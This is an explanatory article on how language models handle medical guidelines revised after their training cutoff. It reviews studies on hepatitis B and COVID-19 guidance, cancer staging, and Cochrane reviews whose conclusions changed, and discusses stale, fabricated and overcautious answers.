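# How language models answer questions about medical guidelines and events newer than their training data

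## Training cutoffs, changing guidelines and the kinds of wrong answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one word after another. People ask them about symptoms, drugs and vaccines, and expect answers that reflect current medicine. But a model learns from text that ends at a certain date. Since then, a professional society may have stopped recommending a drug, or a health authority may have changed who should get a vaccine. A model without access to newer documents can't take the change into account, but it often answers anyway. It may repeat the old advice, make up advice that nobody ever gave, or mix old and new advice. Sometimes it declines to answer or gets the answer right.

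### How a model comes to hold medical knowledge

Developers first train a model to predict the next word of existing text. (The units are in fact tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the word that really came next, then nudges the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that this word would score a little higher. Over a text of words w₁ to w_T, the procedure reduces the sum

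−log p(w₁) − log p(w₂ | w₁) − … − log p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1}),

where p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second word after the first. The sum shrinks as the model puts more probability on the words that actually follow.

Language models acquire medical knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. A model predicts the end of "the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes is" better if its weights favour "metformin", because a great many documents continue that way. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than ten trillion tokens and includes scientific, educational and government pages among the material that the company's web crawler collected. The training objective doesn't depend on whether a statement is still in force, so the model learns to predict both superseded recommendations and their replacements. The older ones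 have often had years longer to accumulate in articles and textbooks.

A model's weights stay the same after training ends, so publishing a new edition of a guideline does not update them. Nor do the weights store each guideline as a separate file that someone could replace. Developers can change the weights later by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A model that works from its weights alone, with no documents or search, answers closed-book. With retrieval, the system finds documents when someone asks a question and adds them to the model's input. Whether a user gets retrieval depends on the product and its settings. Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that an organisation's administrator can switch off web search even for a model that supports it. The same model may therefore search in one hospital and answer closed-book in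 another.

### How old the knowledge is

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Developers usually state this date, which is called the declared cutoff. Anthropic gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, its top model for general use. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November 2026. Counting from the end of June, the model's knowledge was a little over four months old when it came out that day, and it will be more than sixteen months old on 9 November 2027. If a society publishes a new edition of its guideline at the same time every year, the model will by then be missing at least one new edition and possibly two.

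People do keep using models for that long. The preceding model, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September 2026, and Anthropic promises in *Claude Fable 5.1* not to retire it before 1 September 2027. Its declared cutoff is also June 2026, so the upgrade from 5.1 to 5.2 improved performance but added no newer knowledge. Cheaper models can have much older knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least expensive model in the line-up Anthropic showed alongside Fable 5.1, had a knowledge cutoff of February 2025, so its knowledge was eighteen months old while Anthropic still offered it as a current model. A clinic or health app that chose its model on price would have got the most outdated medical knowledge in the line-up.

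A cutoff is also less sharp than a single date suggests. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. According to OpenAI's training summary, however, the web crawl ran until about May and the latest data collection was on 6 August, four weeks before the model reached the European market on 3 September. The late material may not include any medicine. Anthropic distinguishes a training-data cutoff from a "reliable" knowledge cutoff, and its comparison tables list the reliable one. The two dates are the same for Fable 5.1 but five months apart for Haiku 4.5, whose training data runs to July 2025 according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. A guideline revised in the spring of 2025 might be in Haiku 4.5's training data, but with too little text about it for anyone to count on the model having learned it. Researchers can estimate a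 model's effective cutoff, the date after which its knowledge measurably drops, by asking it about dated events.

The same help page warns that a model may not have accurate information about events after its cutoff. The warning is fair, but it helps only people who can tell when they are asking about something recent. This is obvious when the question is about last month's election, but someone who asks how to treat bladder cancer usually doesn't know that the answer changed in the spring.

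### What a clinical guideline is and how it changes

A clinical guideline is a dated set of recommendations for care that a professional society or health authority issues and revises. The European Association of Urology (EAU) publishes guidelines on urological cancers, and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, covers most kinds of cancer. Public bodies also issue guidelines, including the World Health Organization and England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. Typically a panel of specialists reviews the new trials, judges how reliable they are, agrees on wording and publishes a new edition under a year or version number. Revision schedules vary widely. The NCCN guideline for thyroid cancer reached Version 5.2024 before the numbering restarted at Version 1.2025, while other bodies leave a guideline unchanged for a decade.

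Guidelines are advice, and doctors may have good reason to depart from them for a particular patient. A model that gets one wrong has therefore misstated what the guideline recommends, but whether the error would also lead to worse care depends on what changed in the guideline.

Some guideline changes move a numerical threshold. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80, so millions more people met the definition. Other changes redraw categories. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a 3.5-centimetre lung tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, on the same side as the tumour, but no further. Under the eighth edition of the American Joint Committee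 on Cancer's staging rules, which applied to lung cancer through 2024, the disease is stage IIIA. The ninth edition, in effect since 1 January 2025, separates spread to one group of nodes from spread to several, so the same patient is now stage IIIB. For stage IIIA, drug treatment followed by surgery is an expected option, whereas the new grouping favours chemotherapy and radiation together, without surgery. A model that gives the old stage could lead to a chest operation of doubtful benefit.

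A revision may also change the order of treatment. For thyroid cancer that surgeons cannot fully remove and that is invading the organs of the neck or progressing fast, the 2024 NCCN text did not explicitly tell doctors to treat at once, and a doctor following it might first have ordered a whole-body scan with radioactive iodine. Version 1.2025 added that immediate radiation or drug treatment may be most appropriate. Huang and colleagues call the earlier routine of whole-body imaging obsolete in their introduction, but in their comparison of the two versions the scan remains part of the pathway and only should not automatically delay treatment. A grader working from the introduction would mark wrong an answer that the comparison allows.

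The eligible population can also change, often with no effect on most patients. Huang and colleagues describe a 43-year-old man with hepatitis B and cirrhosis who was treated for liver cancer two years earlier. His ultrasound and blood marker are normal. The latest NCCN guideline redefines who is at high risk of liver cancer, but his next step is still to repeat both tests in six months. Finally, a panel may keep a treatment but change the strength of the recommendation, for instance from "offer" to "consider", or it may remove the recommendation.

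### The possible answers, with one drug as the example

Sacituzumab govitecan is an antibody joined to a chemotherapy drug, which it carries to tumour cells. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given it accelerated approval for advanced urothelial carcinoma, the most common form of bladder cancer. Accelerated approval lets a drug onto the market based on early signs of benefit, which a later trial is expected to confirm. According to Huang and colleagues, the 2024 EAU guideline recommended considering the drug and reported that tumours had shrunk in 27% of previously treated patients. The confirmatory evidence was then negative, and the US indication for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. The 2025 guideline keeps the drug in its history of treatments but no longer recommends it.

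Suppose a doctor asks a model in late 2025 whether the EAU guideline recommends sacituzumab govitecan for a patient whose metastatic urothelial carcinoma has progressed after platinum chemotherapy and a checkpoint inhibitor, a common type of immunotherapy. The answers in the table are invented examples of each kind of response.

| Kind of response | What it might look like | How it relates to the guidelines |
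|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No. The 2024 edition did, but the 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the US indication was gone. | Agrees with the 2025 edition |
| Stale answer | Yes, consider it. About 27% of previously treated patients respond. | Agrees with the 2024 edition and passes for current |
| Old content attributed to the new guideline | Yes. The 2025 guideline includes a recommendation to consider it. | The advice is from 2024; the attribution was never true |
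| Fabrication | Yes, together with radiotherapy to the bladder. | Agrees with no edition |
| Mixture of old and new | The US indication has gone, but the guideline still recommends considering the drug. | The first half is current, the second is from 2024 |
| Abstention | The recommendation may have changed since training. Check the current edition. | Makes no claim about the drug |

Huang and colleagues use this hypothetical case to illustrate how a persuasive rationale can hide an outdated recommendation. Almost everything in the answer is true, including the response rate, which comes from a real trial, but its omissions make it dangerous. The patient could suffer severe diarrhoea or a steep fall in white blood cells for a survival benefit that no trial has confirmed, and might miss a better drug or a clinical trial in the meantime.

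Attributing the old advice to the new guideline is arguably worse, because a cautious reader who looks for a source will find one with the right society and year, and a quick check will confirm that the document exists. The reader would have to open the guideline and find the relevant passage to discover the error.

Giving a date can also keep an answer from being stale. "The 2024 guideline recommended considering it, and there may be a newer edition" is true and does not present the old advice as current. It falls between an abstention and a correct answer, so studies that grade answers only as right or wrong have to count it as one or the other. Abstaining is safe but easy to overdo. A model that referred every medical question to the current edition would never give a stale answer, but it would be of little use.

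The table also leaves out cases where the right answer has not changed, such as the man with the normal liver scan. A model would be wrong to abandon good advice in his case because the guideline containing it is new. Huang and colleagues call this over-updating and treat it as a separate kind of failure. A test made up only of changed recommendations cannot detect it.

Stale and fabricated answers look alike, so telling them apart requires checking whether the advice appeared in an earlier edition of the guideline. Not every study does this. To build their training material, Huang and colleagues showed a model current NCCN recommendations, asked whether each was correct, and recorded the alternative it gave when it rejected one. They call these alternatives the model's non-current knowledge but do not require each one to match a past version of the guideline, so some will be stale and others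 invented. The difference may hardly matter for teaching a model the new recommendation, but it does matter for understanding why the model was wrong.

### Is a stale answer a hallucination?

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, a March 2025 preprint by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, defines a medical hallucination as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. One of its five categories, "outdated references", covers errors from relying on obsolete guidelines or data. Another covers invented sources and guidelines. By this definition, the outdated answers about sacituzumab govitecan and radiotherapy are both hallucinations. The definition depends on the effect on the reader, and advice that was once right can still lead to a patient getting the wrong drug.

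Other writers reserve "hallucination" for content that has no basis. Huang and colleagues use "stale" and "outdated" for knowledge that was once correct. The argument for the narrower usage is that the two failures have different causes. A model gives a stale answer because it correctly learned something from a real document that is now out of date, whereas it fabricates an answer when it has learned too little about the subject, or nothing. A newer document would probably correct a stale answer, while a greater readiness to abstain might prevent a fabrication.

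Neither usage is wrong. Kim and colleagues also describe hallucinations in language models in general as outputs that are factually incorrect, inconsistent or poorly grounded in reliable sources. A stale answer is factually incorrect but arguably well grounded, since the 2024 guideline was a reliable source. If one study counts stale answers as hallucinations and another does not, their hallucination rates measure different things, and the same model could do well in one and badly in the other. It is safer to count separately the answers that matched an earlier edition and those that matched no edition.

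### Why the answer is fluent either way

A database search for a missing record returns nothing, but a language model predicts a next word even when its training data lacks the answer. At every step, the model's probabilities over its vocabulary add up to one, so there is always some word to output.

Suppose a model's training data ended before the 2025 EAU guideline appeared, and its input ends with "The 2025 EAU guideline recommends". The model has learned the grammar, clinical tone and usual layout of a recommendation from a vast number of similar sentences about other years, societies and drugs. The words most likely to come next are those that followed similar phrases in 2024 and before. The result will read like a guideline whether or not it matches what the 2025 edition recommends.

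A language model outputs "I don't know" only if training has made that response likely at that point. Developers use fine-tuning to encourage it, with results that differ between models. Kim and colleagues point out that a model may lack exposure to more recent evidence, or fail to bring it up, and may still answer with unwarranted certainty. They connect this certainty with poor calibration, meaning that the confidence of the answers does not match how often they are right.

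Software could catch some of these errors by checking the model's probabilities. When a model has learned nothing about a question, it may spread its probability thinly over many candidate drugs, and software could flag this even though the finished sentence shows no sign of it. A stale answer is less likely to be caught this way. If the old recommendation appeared many times in the training text and the withdrawal never did, the model can give the old drug clearly the highest probability, and its probabilities will look much the same as they do for advice that is still correct.

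## Two guideline changes tested directly: hepatitis B and COVID-19

On 29 March 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) replaced its 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B. Five days later, German researchers began asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, about the new advice. The new guideline could not have been in GPT-4's training data, whereas most studies of this kind have to argue about whether it was. Their paper, *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4's closed-book answers with its answers when the new guideline was attached.

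### Five patients whose treatment depends on the edition

Hepatitis B is a viral liver infection that can become chronic and, over years, scar the organ. Antiviral drugs control the virus, but doctors don't give them to everyone who carries it. They decide partly from the amount of viral DNA in the blood and the level of ALT, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged liver cells. The WHO wanted many more people to qualify. *WHO 2024 Hepatitis B Guidelines and Treatment-Eligible Rate Among Treatment-Naive Patients* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 3% of patients worldwide received treatment in 2022. *Global progress, challenges and strategies in eliminating public threat of viral hepatitis* estimates that at least half of the people who test positive would be eligible under the 2024 criteria.

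Siepmann's group chose topics on which the WHO had changed its advice. A doctor with a special interest in liver disease then wrote five fictional patient cases on those topics, and two other physicians checked that the cases were realistic.

| Patient | WHO advice in 2015 | WHO advice in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Girl of 14 with significant liver scarring but no cirrhosis (the most severe scarring) | Scarring is a reason to treat only in adults, and only once they have cirrhosis | Treat |
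| Man of 36 with viral DNA of 3,000 IU/mL and raised ALT | Treat above 20,000 IU/mL | Treat above 2,000 IU/mL if ALT is raised |
| Pregnant woman of 27, living where tests for viral DNA and a related marker are not available | No recommendation for this setting | Consider preventive tenofovir |
| Man of 46 with osteoporosis and impaired kidneys | Entecavir, or a reduced dose of tenofovir | Entecavir or tenofovir alafenamide |
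| Woman of 52 who needs a viral DNA test, with no laboratory test available | Rapid tests at the point of care are a research gap | Rapid tests are an acceptable alternative |

The 36-year-old man's level of 3,000 units per millilitre is less than a sixth of the 2015 threshold, so a doctor following that edition would not have treated him on these results. The 2024 guideline asks for more than 2,000 units and an ALT level above the upper limit of normal, which it puts at 30 units per litre for men. He meets both conditions and should now get the drug. A model that learned the old threshold can compare his level with it correctly and still wrongly advise against treatment.

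The researchers named the guideline in every question but never gave its year. They used the 2024 title, which differs from the 2015 title by little more than the added word "diagnosis". They asked for the current recommendation only in the question about the pregnant woman. Nothing in the other four questions hinted at a revision, and most people would probably ask the same way.

### What the seven physicians thought

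For each patient, the researchers put the question to GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website, then asked it again in the same chat with the full 2024 guideline attached as a PDF. Seven physicians with eight months to seven years of experience rated the ten answers. They marked whether each answer agreed with the 2024 guideline (yes or no) and scored its other qualities from 1 to 3.

| Average rating | Without the guideline | With the guideline |
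|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the 2024 guideline | 51% | 91% |
| Clear and precise wording | 1.86 | 2.86 |
| Use of the details in the case | 2.34 | 2.91 |
| Absence of textual errors | 2.60 | 2.91 |

The percentages are shares of physicians' votes. Seven physicians each judged five answers, which makes 35 votes, and the percentages correspond to 18 and 32 of them. The 51% therefore doesn't mean that half the answers were right, which is impossible with five answers. Since 18 is not a multiple of seven, the physicians must have disagreed on at least one of the closed-book answers. Their agreement on this question was only fair, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Vague wording may be part of the reason, because an unspecific answer can seem to match either edition.

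The closed-book answers scored 2.60 out of 3 for textual errors, although almost half the votes were that they conflicted with the guideline. That score is more worrying than it looks. Physicians were supposed to deduct marks for statements that made no sense to someone who knows liver disease, and for misreporting the strength of a recommendation or the level of evidence. Old advice doesn't look like a mistake to a doctor, and this advice had been correct a week earlier.

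### How a model can agree with a guideline it has never seen

GPT-4 still won 18 votes without the document, though some of them could be due to luck. Three of the five questions were yes-or-no, and the 2024 answer to all three is yes. A model that tends to recommend treatment would get them right without knowing the 2024 edition. In the case of the man with weak kidneys, entecavir is correct in both editions, so an answer based on the older one would have been half right.

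Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) encountered the same puzzle on a larger scale in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4, sometimes followed guidelines published after its own release, and they read 20 such cases to see why. Some of the recommendations were unchanged from an earlier edition, like the advice that everyone over six months old should have a yearly flu vaccine. That can't explain the answers to the hepatitis vignettes, which are based on advice that changed.

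Their other explanations do carry over. One is that the advice may have been in print before the guideline adopted it. Tan and colleagues give the example of a 2025 recommendation on pregnancy after weight-loss surgery that resembles a consensus paper from 2019. As Wang and colleagues point out, international hepatitis B guidelines set different criteria for treatment, so GPT-4 could have picked up a more generous rule from some other body. Loose grading is another. In one case a guideline recommended a particular drug, tebentafusp, for a cancer of the eye. GPT-4o mentioned only "immunotherapy" among possible options, and the language model that did the grading accepted it because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy. A tired physician might be as generous. (Tan and colleagues also found that ordinary tact was enough to satisfy some recommendations, such as one on encouraging reluctant gamblers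 to seek help, but that hardly matters for a DNA threshold.)

Siepmann and colleagues write that GPT-4 "mostly adhered" to the 2015 guideline when it wasn't given the 2024 one. They may well have seen this in the answers, but the ratings don't establish it, because the physicians compared the answers only with the 2024 guideline. An answer that disagreed with it could have been outdated, fabricated or too vague to classify.

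### How far the hepatitis result can be trusted

The researchers used only five vignettes, all about hepatitis B, and collected one answer to each in each condition. The improvement in agreement was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but that test compared the seven physicians' average scores. It shows that the physicians consistently preferred the answers given with the guideline, but not whether five other questions about hepatitis B would have given the same result.

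The order of the answers is also a flaw. GPT-4 always answered from memory first, then answered again with the document attached, in the same chat as its first answer. Second attempts may be better even without a document. This probably doesn't explain a forty-point gain in agreement, since the attached document was GPT-4's only source for the new WHO text, but it could explain some of the improvement in wording. Using separate chats would have ruled this out.

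It would also have been useful to test the model with the 2015 guideline attached. Without that condition, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new content and how much from having any relevant document. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) uses a related control that gives the model the earlier recommendation but no evidence that it has changed.

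Siepmann and colleagues also deliberately left out patients for whom the two editions agree, because such cases can't show which edition an answer came from. As a result, the study can't detect over-updating. The researchers chose the right document and attached it themselves, which is much easier than what a search system has to do.

Even so, there is strong evidence that GPT-4 could apply the new rules once it had them. For the 36-year-old man, all seven physicians gave the answer GPT-4 wrote with the guideline full marks on every rating.

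### COVID-19 and newer training data

The hepatitis study used the same model throughout and varied the documents it was given. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, instead compares models whose training data ends at different dates, without giving any of them documents.

The study used two versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline, version 5.0.0 of 25 August 2021 and version 11.0.0 of 26 June 2023. Much happened between them, including the US emergency authorisation of the antiviral pill Paxlovid in December 2021. The researchers extracted the differences between the versions, recommendation by recommendation, and automatically generated 363 multiple-choice questions about advice that had changed. They put these to several of OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's LLaMA models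 with identical wording and deterministic settings, which remove randomness from the choice of each word.

GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, which had cutoffs before June 2023, did significantly worse than the models with later data. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B all scored above 90%. The paper concludes from this that "temporal coverage, not mere parameter count" (a measure of model size) drives the gains. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026), which appears to be a later version of the same study, has the same questions and results. It calls the training cutoffs "assumed" and adds a warning that users may trust fluent answers too much.

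Newer data very likely helped, but the comparison can't rule out model size as a cause. Among the five models named, those with newer data were also larger, at least where sizes are public. The numbers in the LLaMA names are billions of parameters, so the recent LLaMA model is more than five times as large as the old one. Tan and colleagues list the sizes of GPT-4o and GPT-5 as "unknown".

Size is not the only alternative explanation. GPT-5 is better than GPT-3.5-Turbo at almost everything, including reading a clinical question carefully and eliminating implausible options. Seeing the same pattern at two companies does little to separate these explanations, because both companies were improving their models while updating the training data. The large number of questions makes each model's score more precise, but the conclusion is about differences between models, and only a handful of models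 were compared.

### Comparisons that would separate data from ability

The most direct experiment would be to train two models of the same size, using the same method, one on text that stops before June 2023 and the other on text that continues past it. This is expensive, but cheaper experiments can answer part of the question.

One way to rule out model size as the explanation is to compare models of similar size with training cutoffs before and after the guideline change. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a cutoff of September 2022 for Llama-2-7B and December 2023 for Llama-3.1-8B. If the newer model scored close to 90% on the COVID-19 questions, size could not be the reason, but better training still could be, because the two models belong to different generations.

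A second set of questions, about recommendations that did not change between the versions, would be more informative still. Suppose that an older model gets 45% of the changed recommendations and 75% of the unchanged ones right, and a newer model gets 92% and 93%. (These figures are invented.) The newer model's gain on unchanged advice is a rough measure of its general improvement, and whatever it gains beyond that on changed advice points to newer data:

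(92 − 45) − (93 − 75) = 47 − 18 = 29 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues report a similar result for cancer guidelines. They trained a small model on current recommendations and tested it on two sets of lung cancer questions, one with a current answer key and one whose key was largely out of date. Its score rose from 45% to 58% on the current set and fell from 33% to 23% on the outdated one. If the model had only become better at answering questions, its score on the outdated set probably would not have fallen.

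The COVID-19 researchers could also sort their 363 questions by the date of each guideline change. The guideline went from version 5 to version 11, so the changes did not all arrive in June 2023. If LLaMA-2-13B has the same September 2022 cutoff as the smaller LLaMA-2 model, some of the changes were already public when its training data ended. The researchers could then compare its results on changes from before and after the cutoff. If it did clearly better on the earlier changes, its size and general ability could not explain the difference.

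A final test is to give a model the missing information and see whether its score recovers, roughly as Siepmann and colleagues did. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) gave models ranging from weak to strong facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between, for example, drugs and diseases. Facts from a public graph changed scores on exam-style questions by at most 3.4 points. Facts made up for the experiment, which no model could have learned, raised accuracy on the questions that needed them from chance level to about 100%. So a missing fact can lower the score of an otherwise capable model. However, once the fact was supplied, the questions were easy enough for a program with no language model to answer by lookup, and treating a patient takes more than that.

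### When newer data is not enough

A late cutoff alone does not ensure that chatbots pick up a guideline within a version or two. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* put the same 12 scenarios to chatbots in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Even in 2025, only some of the chatbots reflected guidelines updated in 2023. Gemini had changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. These changes brought some answers closer to the guidelines and took others further away.

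The COVID-19 result may therefore be a favourable case. Few medical subjects have produced so much text so quickly, and training data up to late 2023 would have included many mentions of the new treatments. Thyroid nodules, by contrast, get far less attention. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, also found a gradual decline for newer guidelines across many subjects, with no sharp drop at the cutoff.

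### More recent models

All the models in both studies are old. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and the hepatitis results appeared 17 months after the researchers had asked their questions. *Beyond GPT-4* describes this as a mismatch between clinical research, which takes years, and model development, which takes months. The June 2023 COVID-19 guideline is well within the training period of any leading model of 2026, so questions about it no longer test how such a model handles advice newer than its training data.

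*Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency*, from October 2026, also compares answers with and without guideline text, using GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model. The model answered each of 34 questions about anaesthesia for orthopaedic surgery three times per condition, which was not done in the hepatitis study. Guideline excerpts improved the answers in side-by-side comparison and made them more consistent. But the questions don't focus on advice that changed after the model's cutoff.

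*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on material that is certainly newer than the model. It collects patients' questions that verified doctors have answered in online medical communities and scores models against criteria drawn from those answers. Of 38 models, 32 did worse on cases from after their cutoff (or their release, where the cutoff was unknown) than on the whole collection. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% overall and 36.8% on cases from January 2026, and retrieval raised the January score to only 37.2%. The much smaller Qwen3-14B fell from 15.5% to 8.7%, and retrieval restored the whole loss.

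Some of these declines may be unrelated to outdated medical knowledge. Models may have seen the older cases in training, which would inflate their scores on those cases, and the January cases may have been harder. GPT-5.2's drop of 2.4 points is far smaller than the forty-point gap in the hepatitis study. This is to be expected, because every hepatitis vignette depended on a changed recommendation, while most patients' questions don't depend on one that changed recently.

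Huang and colleagues tested even later models, without documents, on staging 1,992 cancer cases according to current guidance. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got between 65% and 67% completely right. Some of that guidance may have been in their training data, and a wrong stage did not necessarily come from older guidance. The lung cancer questions with the outdated answer key are more suggestive of outdated advice. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with that key on 51% of them, GPT-5.4 on 82% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 85%. Either GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still giving a lot of superseded advice, or they had learned the old answers from published copies of the questions in their training data.

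## Medical conclusions that were later reversed

A newer training cutoff helps only if the model learns the changes in its training data, and it may not. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight models on medical questions whose answers had changed, in most cases years before the models' training data ended. They concluded that all eight relied on outdated knowledge. Some answers clearly did, but the overall scores are close to what guessing would produce.

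### From systematic reviews to 512 changed answers

In a systematic review, researchers fix a question in advance, search for every relevant study, judge how reliable each one is and combine the results. Guideline panels rely heavily on these reviews. Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in them, publishes its reviews in a standard format that ends with the authors' conclusions. Its authors revise many of the reviews as new trials come in.

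Vladika and colleagues collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to turn each review's objective into a yes-or-no question and label the conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions with answers. A physician and one of the researchers checked 100 of the questions and their labels, and judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the labels correct.

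Cochrane had never updated 12,122 of these reviews. The other 4,379 were successive versions of reviews on 1,535 questions, and the label had changed for 512 of those questions. These 512 questions make up a second dataset, MedChangeQA, which pairs each question's latest label with its most recent outdated one. The two annotators checked all its labels by hand.

| Label | Outdated version | Latest version |
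|---|---|---|
| Supported | 152 | 221 |
| Refuted | 123 | 131 |
| Not enough information | 237 | 160 |

Only 115 of the 512 questions (22%) reversed in the ordinary sense, switching between "supported" and "refuted". Every label changed, so the 237 questions that started without enough information gained a definite answer, and the 160 that ended without enough information lost one, leaving 512 − 237 − 160 = 115.

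### Antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections

Vladika and colleagues illustrate their dataset with a Cochrane review, *Long-term antibiotics for preventing recurrent urinary tract infection in children*. They quote a 2011 conclusion that large trials were still needed and a 2019 conclusion that antibiotics may reduce the risk of another infection. The label changes from "not enough information" to "supported".

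The conclusion did change, but the first date is wrong. The sentence about large trials comes from the 2006 version. In the 2011 version, the reviewers had already concluded that long-term antibiotics "appear to reduce the risk" of another infection.

| Version | Children in trials against placebo or no treatment | Relative risk with antibiotics | Reviewers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 151 | 0.36 | Large, well-designed trials needed |
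| 2006 | 406 | 0.44 (positive urine culture) | Large, well-designed trials needed |
| 2011 | 1,069 | 0.68 in the more reliable trials | Antibiotics appear to help, but the benefit is small |
| 2019 | 1,088 | 0.68 in the more reliable trials | Antibiotics may help, but the benefit may be small |

A relative risk of 0.68 means 32% fewer infections. The estimated benefit was largest when the reviewers, who didn't trust the early trials, were least willing to draw a conclusion. A model that had learned only the 2001 figures might well answer "supported", and the test would count that as up-to-date knowledge.

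### Eight models and a random guesser

The researchers gave the models no outside sources and asked them to answer each question with one of the three labels and a short explanation. The models were released between August 2023 and January 2025, so the scores do not measure the leading models of 2026. Two of the tested models, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, had extra training on biomedical papers.

The table shows how often each model gave the outdated label, and its F1 score against each set of labels. F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it uses a label) with recall (what share of the questions with that label it finds). The F1 scores are averages over the three labels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

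| Model | Outdated answers | F1, outdated labels | F1, latest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 |

Six models matched the outdated labels better than the latest ones. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 did the opposite, by 7.4 and 3.9 points. (The paper prints 2.9 for OLMo 2, which doesn't fit its own scores.)

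Someone guessing at random among the three labels would pick the outdated one about a third of the time, or on about 171 of the 512 questions. About 95% of such guessers would pick it between 29.3% and 37.4% of the time, and five of the eight models fall within that range. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most outdated answers, about 208, which is 37 more than the average guesser.

Even that excess may not come from memory. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match the outdated label on 46% of the questions, and its F1 score would be 5.2 points higher on the outdated labels than on the latest ones. A model that always answered "supported" would score 4.8 points higher on the latest labels. Of the eight models, only Llama 3.3 shows a difference too large to result from favoring one answer.

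The instructions may also have encouraged caution. The researchers told GPT-4o mini, which assigned the labels, to choose "supported" or "refuted" even where the reviewers' certainty was low. The tested models got no such instruction, so a model that treated weak evidence as insufficient would have used the third label more often than GPT-4o mini did. That label was more common among the old verdicts, so the model would have looked outdated.

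Average recall is a fairer measure because a model's tendency to favour certain labels doesn't affect it. If a model picks the three labels with probabilities a, b and c whatever the question, its recall for each label equals that probability, so its average recall is (a + b + c)/3 = 1/3. The models' average recall was between 35% and 40% on the outdated labels and between 31% and 39% on the latest ones. Recall was slightly higher on the outdated labels, but both ranges are close to 1/3, which suggests that the models learned little about either set. The 115 direct reversals would have made a cleaner test, because their old and new answers are opposites and a cautious answer matches neither.

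The written explanations are better evidence of outdated knowledge. When asked whether probiotics protect very premature babies from necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, Mistral 24B answered "supported" and cited a Cochrane review from 2014. That review did strongly recommend a change in practice, but the 2023 version called for further large trials. Vladika and colleagues give 2023 as the cutoff for all the models, so the 2023 review may have been published too late to be in Mistral's training data. They report that outdated references were the most common reason for wrong labels in the many answers they read, but give no count.

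Another of their examples is less convincing. In 2006, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take drugs to prevent malaria, and in 2019 they concluded that doing so was beneficial. Llama 3.3 answered that it was not recommended. Vladika and colleagues call this answer outdated, but it matches neither conclusion.

### Old changes that the models could have learned

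Most of the latest labels date from before 2023, so the models' training data could have included them. The new conclusion about urinary infections had been public for about twelve years. If a model still gives the old conclusion, a later training cutoff would not obviously correct it.

The full dataset shows the same pattern. Vladika and colleagues averaged the scores of five models by the year of the review, and the average for every year after 2016 was lower than for any year before 2016. Because the decline starts in 2017, a 2023 training cutoff can't explain it.

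But this decline may have causes other than stale answers. Cochrane never updated most of the reviews in the full set, so the decline comes mostly from newer findings that had no older version for a model to repeat. The questions also have no dates. The one about urinary infections is worded the same in its old and new versions, so a model that gives the old verdict to both gets the earlier one right and the later one wrong. The mix of labels may also have changed over the years.

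### How often the training data mentions each review

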